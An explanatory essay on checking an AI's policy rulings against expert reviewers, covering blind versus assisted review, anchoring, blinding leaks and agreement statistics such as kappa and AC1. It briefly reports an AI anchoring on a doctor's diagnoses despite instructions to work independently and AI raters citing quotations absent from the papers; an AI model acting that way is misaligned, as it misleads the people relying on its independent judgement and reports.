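Doctors revised their answers far more often when an AI gave them evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. This is the best evidence that experts who review blind miss things an AI could have pointed out.

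The sources also misled people. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI. If they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive sources at random, but the pattern is worrying for policy decisions, where an AI can nearly always quote a clause of the rule in its favour.

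#### Trials with more reassuring results

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found little overall difference between doctors who saw an AI's analysis before doing their own and those who saw it after. Seventy doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, and graders scored their answers without knowing which group they came from. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and the baseline without AI was 75%. The three-point gap could be chance, because the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

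The trial also found that the AI anchored on the doctor's diagnoses. The AI had been told to analyse each case independently, even if the doctor had already typed in an answer. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. A team that uses the rule-first design should therefore save the AI's ruling before the AI can see the expert's.

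Pathologists in a randomised trial of an AI for lung disease seldom adopted its errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that pathologists harmfully adopted its mistake in 12. In another trial, with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a computer could distinguish the notes of doctors who had received AI help from those of doctors who had not, and found that the computer did little better than guessing. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, but notes can look alike even if the AI changed some decisions.

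Experts sometimes follow bad advice from an AI. They seem most likely to do so when the case is hard and they have come to trust the AI or it appears to have evidence. The experts in these trials were not applying a written policy, so the size of the effect on policy decisions is unknown.

### What blind review costs

The main argument for assisted review is that experts' time is scarce. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had two people check an AI's labels for the emotions that 40 Polish texts might evoke. Agreement between the two people, and between each of them and the AI, was 70% to 80%. The researchers then had the same people label without seeing the AI's labels. This took about 50% longer and lowered agreement only slightly, so the researchers showed the labels again for another 160 texts.

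The result suggests that anchoring was weak, but the comparison was very small and the order was not random. The annotators worked blind after practising on the AI's labels, so they might have learned to label as the AI did, which would keep agreement high. Langner and colleagues also gave them no definitions of the labels, so the task was very different from applying a detailed rule.

Other studies disagree about the time saved. Schroeder and colleagues found no saving, and the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. People who used *ROBoto2* (2025), an AI tool that helps experts judge the risk of bias in clinical trials, saved time on the assessment itself and spent that time finding and judging evidence. The paper acknowledges that seeing the AI's output may also have biased them.

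Even if blind review takes 50% longer, a validation study may have time for it. With assistance, the 50-hour review of 200 requests would take about 33 hours. The team would save about 17 hours but would not know how independent the reference is of the AI's decisions. The saving matters much more to an organisation that has people approve thousands of decisions a day.

### A study that used both kinds of review

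*Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) shows how a small team can combine assisted and blind review. The study examined how the written policies of 20 Australian universities apply to 15 invented cases of students using AI, such as a student who discloses that an AI wrote one paragraph. Each of the 300 combinations received one of five labels, from "clearly permitted" to "clearly prohibited", with "indeterminate" used where the policies did not support an answer.

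An AI agent, Claude Code, found relevant passages and proposed labels and reasons. Fixed rules then put 201 of the 300 rows in a queue for human review, for reasons such as ambiguity or conflict in the policies. Poudyal reviewed all 201 with the AI's work in view. A second coder, working without AI, then labelled a stratified sample of 75 rows that covered every university and every case. This coder could not see the earlier labels, reasons or confidence ratings.

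The blind coder agreed with the earlier label on 43 of the 75 rows (57.3%), with a kappa of 0.395 (95% confidence interval 0.244 to 0.539). Two-thirds of the disagreements were about whether a rule clearly or only possibly prohibited something, or whether a policy allowed something on conditions or gave no answer. Without the blind sample, readers would not have known that these labels were so uncertain.

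Poudyal handled the disagreements well by publishing both coders' labels and leaving the 300 original labels unchanged, because correcting only the sampled quarter would have mixed two standards.

The study kept no record of what changed during the review of the 201 rows, so nobody can tell how many of the AI's proposals Poudyal corrected. Saving the AI's original labels in their own column would have shown this with almost no extra effort. Poudyal reviewed all the rows in one day, which allows about three minutes a row if the day was ten hours long.

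It is also unclear why the two coders disagreed so often. The AI may have influenced Poudyal, or the policies may be vague. A third person could have labelled the same 75 rows blind. If the two blind coders had also agreed on only 57% of them, vague policies would be the likelier explanation. If they had agreed on 80%, the AI's influence would be a likely cause, along with Poudyal's own labelling habits.

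### How blinding leaks

The choice of cases can reveal the AI's ruling. In the workflow study, the AI judge had passed half of the 100 items and failed the other half. An annotator who knows this and has just passed eight items in a row may start to look for reasons to fail the next one. Reviewers should not know the mix, and a file of refusals should include some permitted requests.

The wording of a case file can also reveal the AI's decision. If the file contains a summary written by the AI, the summary may stress whatever led the AI to refuse. Experts who use the system at work may recognise its style or know that it tends to refuse anything that mentions passwords. *MARO* (2026) had six reviewers compare answers from two AI systems to questions about Korean policy reports. It hid both the systems' names and the number of sources behind each answer, because that number can identify a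 system.

Reviewers may also discuss cases with each other. The three annotators in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) never saw the AI's labels, but they discussed the cases they disagreed on before settling their own labels. According to the paper, the final labels therefore don't measure agreement between independent people. If one reviewer has learned the AI's ruling, they can pass it on to the whole panel during discussion. The software should lock each person's first ruling before any discussion and keep it afterwards.

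### Testing whether the blinding held

A team can test whether the AI's decisions leaked to reviewers by asking them, once their rulings are final, to guess how the AI ruled on each case. Researchers running drug trials similarly ask patients to guess whether they received the drug or the placebo.

A high share of correct guesses doesn't prove a leak. In the worked example, an expert who assumed that the AI always agreed would guess correctly on 182 of 200 requests. The 18 requests on which they differed are a better test, because an expert with no inside information would usually guess wrong on them. The team can score the guesses with a simple version of an index that statisticians use in drug trials:

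score = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all cases, including "don't know"

An expert who assumes the AI agreed with them will guess its decision wrongly on all 18 disputed requests and score −1. If the expert instead guesses 12 correctly and 3 wrongly and answers "don't know" to 3, the score is (12 − 3)/18 = 0.5, and the team should look for a leak of the AI's decisions.

The expert may simply know the AI's habits. To check this, the team can show only the text of the 18 requests to a colleague who knows the system equally well but has not seen the review files or talked to the panel. If the colleague's guesses are much less accurate, something in the files or conversations probably revealed the rulings. If they are equally accurate, the team needs some reviewers who have never used the system.

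### A trial that would settle the dispute

A decisive trial would recruit experts in a real policy and give them requests that the policy's final interpreter has already ruled on, without telling them those rulings. It would randomly assign each expert's cases to fully blind, rule-first or assisted review, rotating the assignments so that each request goes through all three designs with a different expert for each. The trial needs fully blind review even though rule-first review also begins with a blind ruling, because experts may try less hard if they know they will see the AI's answer afterwards.

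The AI's decisions should include mistakes in both directions, with the reasons the AI gave for them. These should be real mistakes, because invented ones might be easier to spot. The main outcome would be how often experts ruled correctly when the AI was wrong. The trial should also measure how often they ruled correctly when it was right, how long they took, and how close each design's estimate came to the AI's true error rate.

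Suppose that experts reviewing blind rule correctly on 85% of the requests that the AI got wrong, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75% under assisted review. They need about 250 rulings on such requests for each design. If a quarter of the AI's decisions are wrong, each design needs 1,000 rulings, and the three designs together need 3,000, or 100 from each of 30 experts. The real number would be higher, because rulings by the same expert or on the same request are not independent. A lower, more realistic error rate would also require more rulings, but too high a rate might teach the experts to distrust the AI.

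If assisted experts caught as many of the AI's mistakes as blind ones did, and worked faster, there would be little reason to pay for blind review. If they caught fewer, the trial would show how much assisted studies underestimate the AI's error rate. Blind experts might also do worse on requests the AI got right, because they missed facts it had found. The rule-first design would then be the strongest choice, provided the team reported the locked rulings separately and had someone else examine each change of mind.

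## Which agreement statistic to report, and how high it must be

The choice of statistic can change the conclusion about how well the AI's rulings match the expert's. In the worked example, the two agreed on 91% of the 200 requests. Cohen's kappa for those rulings is 0.59, but Gwet's AC1 is 0.88, so a company that wanted a better result could get one by reporting AC1 instead of kappa.

### High agreement with a low kappa

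In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described how two raters can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa if one label is much more common than the other. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates this with invented sets of 100 cases.

| | Both say yes | Only one says yes | Both say no | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
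| Labels balanced | 40 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mostly yes | 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Nearly all yes | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

The raters in the first two rows disagree equally often, but kappa is less than half as high in the second. Both raters in the second row say yes most of the time, so they would match on 78% of cases by chance, compared with 50% when the labels are balanced. Their 85% agreement is therefore a smaller improvement over chance. In the last row, raw agreement is highest and kappa is below zero. According to *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, doctors and researchers have long been unhappy about results like these.

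Feinstein and Cicchetti also noticed that kappa can rise when the raters say yes at different rates. In two more of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the raters agree on 60% of cases. Kappa is 0.17 if both say yes 60% of the time, but 0.26 if one says yes 60% of the time and the other 30%. Kappa is higher in the second table because those raters would agree less often by chance. This is a problem when checking an AI, because a system that refuses far more often than the expert can get a higher kappa than one that refuses about as often, even if both agree with the expert on the same share of cases.

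### Five ways to estimate chance agreement

Most of the alternatives to Cohen's kappa use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently. In the table below, p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates of the AI (0.15) and the expert (0.10), and p is their average (0.125).

| Statistic | Chance agreement | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 0.780 | 0.59 |
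| Scott's pi | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.781 | 0.59 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for Scott's pi, with a small-sample correction | 0.781 | 0.59 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | Always 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.82 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | 0.219 | 0.88 |

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement as if the two raters ruled independently on every case, each with their own refusal rate. Scott's pi does the same with a single shared rate. The two statistics are nearly equal here because 15% and 10% are close, but they differ more when the rates are far apart. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's example, with rates of 60% and 30%, pi is 0.19 and kappa is 0.26. For the same observed agreement, kappa is higher when the raters' rates differ, and pi removes most of that increase. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi to larger panels, and the two are identical with two raters.

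Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is the probability that two rulings drawn at random without replacement from all 400 (200 from the AI and 200 from the expert) would differ, which is 21.9% here. The AI and the expert differed on 9% of requests, so alpha is 1 − 0.090/0.219, or 0.59. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, show that alpha differs from the pooled calculation behind pi only in drawing without replacement. This multiplies the expected disagreement by 400/399 here, but by 14/13 in a study with two raters and seven cases.

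The prevalence-adjusted kappa, which three statisticians proposed in 1993, calculates chance agreement as if two people were tossing fair coins. When the choice is permit or refuse, it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. It therefore adds no information to the 91% raw agreement and ignores how rare refusals are.

Kilem Gwet explained the reasoning behind AC1 in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). Gwet supposed that raters are certain about some cases and label the rest by tossing a fair coin. They agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing, and then they match half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly they use the labels, with the formula 4p(1 − p). In the worked example, the formula gives guessing on about 44% of requests, and half of that is the chance agreement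 of 0.219 in the table. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Gwet's chance agreement cannot exceed 0.5, even if some raters label at random.

### Whether the drop in kappa is an artefact

Gwet and other defenders of AC1 say the puzzle comes from the way kappa estimates chance agreement. In the worked example, Cohen's formula counts 156 of the 182 matches as chance agreement. But the expert read every request, and most were probably easy, such as requests for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. Two competent reviewers permit those because they are plainly acceptable, so it seems odd to attribute their agreement to chance.

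Many researchers have found the argument for AC1 persuasive. Citations of Gwet's 2008 article rose from 3 in 2010 to 160 in 2021, and one letter to a medical journal criticised a team for using kappa instead of AC1. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, reply that AC1 measures something different from kappa. AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is how often two independent raters with the same refusal rate p would disagree. As one label comes to dominate, this term shrinks, so AC1 rises for the same raw agreement, while kappa falls. Suppose that two reviewers each refuse 10 of 100 requests and never refuse the same one. They agree on 80 requests, the lowest number possible at those rates, yet their AC1 is 0.76, while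 their kappa is −0.11.

Vach and Gerke also reject the claim that AC1 is less biased, because Gwet tested both statistics against a "true" value defined by AC1's own model. They leave open whether AC1 could be useful with its own scale of interpretation.

The best argument for using Cohen's kappa on policy decisions is that it would be 0 for an AI that permits everything. Such an AI would match the expert on 180 of the 200 requests, and its AC1 would be 0.890, slightly above the 0.885 of the system that caught 16 of the 20 violations. A team that chose between the two by AC1 would pick the one that catches no violations. Shankar and Bangdiwala's preferred alternative, the B-statistic, has the same problem. For each label, it squares the number of requests that both the AI and the expert gave that label, and multiplies the AI's total for the label by the expert's. It then divides the sum of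 the squares by the sum of the products, which gives 0.90 for the AI that permits everything and 0.89 for the other system.

Kappa's defenders say that when one label is rare, the cases provide little evidence of skill. Agreement on 166 ordinary requests hardly shows that the AI and the expert read the rule the same way. Most of the evidence comes from the 34 requests that at least one of them refused, and both refused only 16 of those.

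Still, kappa values are hard to compare across studies. In the table below, the AI has the same sensitivity and specificity as in the worked example, and only the share of requests that are violations changes.

| Share of violations | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.59 | 0.88 | 53% |
| 1% | 92% | 0.15 | 0.91 | 9% |

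The kappa of 0.15 is suitably low for a system whose refusals are nearly all wrong, while the AC1 of 0.91 makes the system look reliable. But a company that tested its AI on a sample in which half the cases were violations would report a kappa of 0.72 for a system that might score 0.15 on its real workload. Kappa is the better choice when the rare label matters most, as long as the sample has a realistic mix of cases and the report states that mix.

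### What a kappa near zero can mean

The puzzle arose with real reviewers in a study in Iceland, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026). The study tested a University of Iceland service that uses AI to answer questions about the European Union, before a referendum on reopening talks about joining. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs scored 449 answers on seven yes-or-no criteria. The researchers measured agreement on the 82 answers that more than one student scored.

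| Criterion | Same verdict | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate scope | 88% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Relevant sources | 76% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| No hallucinations | 74% | −0.21 | −0.14 | 0.66 |

The students were more reliable at spotting hallucinations (invented facts) than at judging sources according to AC1, but much less reliable according to the other two measures. Einarsson and colleagues chose AC1 as their main measure and attributed the negative kappa to the paradox, since the students found no hallucinations in most answers.

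The explanation is arithmetically correct, but it also seems that when one student reported a hallucination, a second almost never confirmed it. If two students had scored each of the 82 answers, and only one of them had reported a hallucination in 22 answers and neither had in the other 60, agreement would be 73%, alpha −0.15 and AC1 0.65, almost exactly the published results. Some answers had more than two reviewers, so the real pattern must have been a little different. A service that relied on one such reviewer to catch hallucinations would have little reason to trust the result.

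In other studies, a coefficient of zero means almost nothing. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had AI models judge the same chatbot responses in English and in five translations. One task was to judge whether the chatbot had refused to answer each of 300 questions, many of them requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The model Command-A was consistent across languages 99.89% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.00. A single odd verdict among the 1,800 would produce exactly those figures. The chatbot had hardly ever refused, so the test could not show whether Command-A would recognise a refusal. Another judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the same verdict every time, so the expected disagreement was zero and its alpha was undefined.

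Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore reported raw agreement beside alpha. The two studies suggest publishing the counts as well, so that readers can tell whether the raters disagreed on the rare cases or had hardly any to rate.

### Matching the statistic to the design

Much of the choice depends on who rules on which cases. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives a set of rules that works for most expert reviews:

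| Who rules | Labels without an order | Ordered scale |
|---|---|---|
| The same two raters on every case | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa, or alpha for ordered scales |
| Three or more raters, with the same number on each case | Fleiss' kappa | Alpha for ordered scales |
| A varying number of raters, or missing rulings | Krippendorff's alpha | Alpha for ordered scales |

Cohen's kappa suits the worked example, because one AI and one expert ruled on all 200 requests. It doesn't suit a rotating panel, because the formula uses each rater's own refusal rate. If "reviewer 1" is Anna on Monday and Piotr on Tuesday, that rate mixes two people's rulings. Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's rulings, so the reviewers can change as long as each request gets the same number of rulings. If some requests have two rulings and others four, Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated from all of them.

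A team should report one figure for how well the experts agree with each other and another for how well the AI matches them, rather than pooling all the raters. If three experts always agreed with each other, and the AI agreed with them as often as in the worked example, Fleiss' kappa for all four raters would be 0.77. That looks respectable, but kappa between the AI and each expert would be only 0.59.

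Menzner and Leidner show that raw agreement can be misleadingly high when a policy has many clauses and reviewers may mark more than one for the same request. Reviewers agree that irrelevant clauses don't apply, so adding such clauses to the list raises agreement. Chance-corrected agreement pooled across clauses weights each clause by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of requests on which reviewers mark it. A clause marked on half of all requests therefore has about 25 times the weight of one marked on 1%, and the overall figure may barely reflect agreement on a rare but dangerous violation. Agreement on such a clause needs its own line in the report.

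#### Ordered scales and weights

On an ordered scale, measuring agreement also requires deciding how much worse a large disagreement is than a small one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing deployed AI systems on a four-point scale, from 1 (available now) to 4 (speculative). An engineer who had not seen the ratings then rated seven of them. The two agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 unweighted, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights.

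The published figures fit ratings of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 from Ansari and 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 from the engineer. Pairing each of Ansari's ratings with each of the engineer's makes 49 pairs, and the sum of their penalties is the penalty expected by chance in 49 cases. The actual penalty is 2 in 7 cases, or 14 in 49.

| Weights | Penalty for one point apart | Penalty for two points apart | Expected penalty (49 pairs) | Kappa |
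|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 − 14/30 = 0.53 |
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 38 | 1 − 14/38 = 0.63 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 4 | 54 | 1 − 14/54 = 0.74 |

The actual penalty is the same in every row because the raters never differed by more than one point. Heavier weights raise only the penalty expected by chance, so the same two disagreements look milder.

Ansari handled this well. The instructions to the engineer had already specified quadratic weights. If Ansari had chosen the weights after seeing the results, readers could reasonably have suspected that they were picked to give the highest number. The paper also gives all three results and notes that changing one rating would move the weighted kappa by about 0.13.

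Weights should reflect how much each disagreement matters in practice. On a scale from "clearly compliant" to "clearly not compliant", quadratic weights make sense if a one-point difference rarely changes what happens to the product. If a regulator approves everything scored 4 or 5, the step from 3 to 4 matters more than the step from 4 to 5, and the team should also report agreement on pass or fail. Weights make no sense for labels without an order, such as those in the study of Australian university policies, where "indeterminate" has no obvious place between "permitted" and "prohibited".

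#### How often researchers follow these rules

Caban surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on evaluating AI agents and counted 26 that gave no chance-corrected statistic of any kind, 11 that used one that didn't fit their design, 5 that gave only raw agreement, 2 that used a suitable statistic without explaining how to interpret it, and 11 that got everything right. Raw agreement isn't corrected for chance either, so the number of papers without a chance-corrected statistic appears to be 31.

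Caban was the only human who classified the papers. The other three raters were AI models from Nvidia, Google and Alibaba, which read all 55 papers without seeing Caban's answers. The four raters reached an alpha of 0.834 on which statistic each paper reported, but only 0.536 on what, if anything, was wrong with the paper's choice. The claim that 80% of the papers fell short therefore rests largely on Caban's judgement, and the four raters' figures ranged from 61% to 84%. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

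The finding about missing statistics is more secure because anyone can check it by reading the papers. But Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and five contained no rating study, so the survey can't show how common the problem is in the field.

### How high is high enough

The most familiar scale for interpreting kappa comes from a 1977 article by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. In 1991 Douglas Altman published a version in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "good" and 0.21 to 0.40 is still "fair". *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* prints both scales and warns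 that they are little help in understanding what a kappa means for patients.

Klaus Krippendorff proposed stricter limits for alpha, requiring at least 0.800 before researchers rely on a set of labels and allowing tentative conclusions down to 0.667. He designed these limits to judge whether human coding is consistent enough to support research findings, not whether an AI should be allowed to refuse customers' requests. Caban adapts them to AI evaluation, with 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for judging safety or fairness, and 0.80 for results that decide whether a system is deployed or complies with a law. Caban presents the last two as proposals, and they are conventions too.

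In the worked example, the AI's kappa of 0.59 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, and its alpha of 0.59 is too low even for a tentative conclusion. Its AC1 of 0.88 would be "almost perfect" on the same scale, but Vach and Gerke say the scale should not be applied to AC1, because it was meant for kappa and AC1 is usually higher. Einarsson and colleagues nevertheless cite the scale for interpreting their coefficients, with AC1 as the main one.

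No single threshold suits every review, even for one statistic. The same AI had a kappa of 0.72 when half the requests were violations and 0.15 when 1% were, so whether it met a fixed limit of 0.60 would depend on the share of violations. Two systems can also have the same kappa but make very different errors, as the AI and its rival did earlier. Even near-perfect agreement doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since 40 moderators who agreed that closely left up the cartoon that compared Serbs to rats.

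Agreement between people is usually a better yardstick than a fixed scale. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which two people judging an AI's answers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. The best automated judge, a single GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.567, and a panel of three AI judges reached 0.432. The 0.567 counts as "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but it is far below the agreement between the two people.

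That yardstick fails if the people hardly agree with each other either. In another study that Caban cites, three psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health and had an alpha of −0.203, which an AI could easily match. Caban argues that researchers who get such a result should accept that the raters don't yet have a clear enough definition of what they are rating, rather than lower the threshold.

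A company can set a pass mark by starting from the errors it will accept. Suppose it wants the AI to catch at least 17 of the 20 violations in the worked example and to make no more than 6 wrong refusals. A system that only just met both limits would have a kappa of 0.77. But another system could reach 0.77 with a different balance of errors, so the company should judge the AI by the two limits rather than by kappa.

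### How precise a kappa is

A kappa from a sample is an estimate, and often a rough one. A simple formula for its standard error is

√(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of cases) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the 200 requests, the standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 200) / 0.22, or 0.092. The 95% confidence interval is 0.59 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.41 to 0.77. A fuller formula, which most statistical software uses, gives 0.42 to 0.76. On either interval, the AI's agreement with the expert could be anywhere from barely moderate to well into the substantial range, and the team can't tell whether it is above Krippendorff's lower limit. The expert would have to review about 650 requests to narrow the interval to 0.10 either side of the estimate.

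With 20 requests, kappa is nearly useless because a single ruling can change it so much. Suppose that the AI and the expert both refuse 2 requests and both permit 16, and that each also refuses one that the other permits. Kappa is 0.61 ("substantial" agreement), and the simple formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 1.12, although kappa can't exceed 1. If the AI had also refused the request that only the expert refused, kappa would be 0.83 ("almost perfect"). If it had instead permitted one of the two requests that both refused, kappa would be 0.32 ("fair").

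For small samples, a bootstrap gives a safer confidence interval for kappa than the formula does. The computer draws thousands of new samples from the reviewed cases, allowing repeats, and calculates kappa for each. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which therefore can't extend above 1. A bootstrap still can't make up for having only three or four refusals among the reviewed cases.

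Gwet argues in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that many programs, including SPSS, calculate the variance of Fleiss' kappa with a formula that is invalid for confidence intervals, and proposes a replacement. A team that uses Fleiss' kappa for a panel of reviewers should check which formula its software uses before reporting a confidence interval.

Like the intervals for error rates, all of these intervals cover only the uncertainty from which cases the team happened to draw, not the chance that another expert would have ruled differently.

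### What to report

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti suggested a remedy for their own puzzle by reporting agreement on each label separately. Agreement on refusals is twice the number of cases that both raters refused, divided by the two raters' total number of refusals. In the worked example this is 2 × 16 / (30 + 20), or 64%. For permissions it is 2 × 166 / (170 + 180), or 95%. The AI that permits everything also gets 95% for permissions, but it gets 0% for refusals, so its failure is obvious. Even Gwet, who prefers a different coefficient, wrote in *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) that a summary measure can't answer every specific question about a study.

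A report on the 200 requests could give the results like this:

- **Full table:** both refused 16, only the AI refused 14, only the expert refused 4, and both permitted 166.
- **Raw agreement:** 91%.
- **Agreement on each label:** 64% for refusals and 95% for permissions.
- **Coefficient chosen in advance:** Cohen's kappa, because the same AI and the same expert ruled on every request.
- **Result:** 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.77.

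The full table matters most, because readers can calculate every other figure from it, including any coefficient they prefer. With a panel, the equivalent is a count of the requests that no reviewer refused, that one refused, and so on, plus a separate table comparing the AI with each reviewer.

The team should write down which coefficient and any weights it will use before it sees the rulings. Menzner and Leidner recommend this and suggest reporting at least one alternative coefficient, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice. If the team reports AC1 as the alternative, it should explain why AC1 is so much higher than kappa, because otherwise some readers will remember only the AC1 value of 0.88.

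## Whether reviewers should be trained to agree

If two experts reach a kappa of only 0.40 with each other, their organisation can just publish the figure, or it can find out why they differ and train them to rule more alike. People who favour training argue that a rule is unfair to users if its meaning depends on who reads it, and that an AI can't be held to a standard its judges don't share. Opponents reply that some experts disagree for good reasons, and that training may hide such disagreement without resolving it.

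### How a calibration session works

In a calibration session, reviewers judge the same cases, compare their answers and agree on how to interpret the policy. Suppose three reviewers are about to check an AI that enforces a policy against fraud. The team draws 100 requests at random, splits them into two sets of 50, and holds back the second.

1. Each reviewer rules on the first 50 requests alone and notes the clause and the fact that decided each ruling. The team calculates agreement now.
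2. The software shows everyone's rulings at the same moment, so nobody can change an answer to match a senior colleague's.
3. The reviewers discuss the requests on which they split. Two of them may have refused a fake bank email because nobody could confirm that the user trains bank staff, while the third took the user's word for it.
4. Someone with authority over the rule decides the point and writes it into the guidance, with an example. The new text might allow practice emails that contain no working link.
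5. The reviewers rule on the second 50 requests alone, and the team calculates agreement again.

The first measurement has to come before the discussion because reviewers who have just talked a case through will usually give the same answer, even if they would have ruled differently on their own. The second measurement needs new requests because reviewers remember what the group decided about the old ones. Splitting the requests at random beforehand makes it unlikely that the second set is much easier than the first.

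The team should keep all 100 requests out of the later validation study. It should also give the AI the new guidance before testing it, or the experts and the AI will apply different rules.

Adjudication settles only the disputed case. Unless someone then changes the guidance, the same reviewers may disagree again on the next request of the same kind.

Neither process guarantees a correct answer. Suppose two reviewers see 20 requests from people who say they train staff, and one permits them all while the other refuses them all. Exactly one reviewer is right about each request, so their average accuracy is 50%. After a session in which the stricter reviewer argues better, both refuse all 20. They now agree on every request, but if the policy's owner would have permitted 14 of them, their accuracy has fallen to 30%.

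### Written guidance for a medical checklist

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a checklist called RoB 2 for judging whether bias could have distorted the result of a clinical trial. Raters answer detailed questions in five areas, then rate the risk of bias as "low", "some concerns" or "high". Using the checklist is fairly close to applying a policy, since its rules are long and the raters are experts.

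Four raters agreed very little at first when they judged 70 trials for *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020). Their Fleiss' kappa for the overall risk of bias was 0.16. They had the official guidance but did no calibration exercise, according to the team's conference abstract, *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*.

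In a second study, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), four raters worked on 16 trials of cannabis-based treatments for multiple sclerosis. This study added a calibration step, in which the raters judged five trials, discussed them, and wrote a document on how to answer each question for this condition and treatment.

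| | Overall kappa |
|---|---|
| First five trials, before the document | −0.15 |
| The same five trials, with the document | 0.11 |
| The other 11 trials, with the document | 0.42 |

The 0.42 is the more useful result because the raters had not discussed those 11 trials. But nobody rated them without the document, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The first five trials may have been harder, which would explain why agreement on them stayed low even after the raters discussed them. The study had no answer key, so it can't show whether the raters became more accurate.

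The work took about 40 hours, and the average time to assess a trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41, though some of that drop probably came from practice. If each rater spent the full 40 hours, each would have to assess about 19 trials to save that much time, which is more trials than this review contained. A company that applies one policy to thousands of requests a day would make up the time much sooner.

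General guidance doesn't seem to be enough. Moore, Higgins and Dwan (2023) report in *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials* that, in 19 months as Cochrane editors, they often saw people use the risk-of-bias tool RoB 2 in ways its developers had not intended, despite detailed guidance, webinars and answers to common questions. Some people judged a whole study, although the tool is meant for judging one particular result.

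#### Perfect agreement on doubtful answers

*Effect of standardized training* (da Costa, Beckett and colleagues, 2017) reports a small experiment with the checklist's previous version that measured agreement and accuracy separately. Four doctoral students were randomly assigned to two kinds of training. All four heard the same one-hour lecture. Two also received standardised instructions and practised on ten articles, and an experienced rater went over their answers after the fifth and the tenth. This took about eight hours in total. The members of each pair then assessed 56 trials of physical therapy separately before agreeing on a joint answer for each.

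| Weighted kappa across the checklist's items | Lecture only | Lecture and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two students | 0 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Between the pair's joint answer and two experienced raters | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

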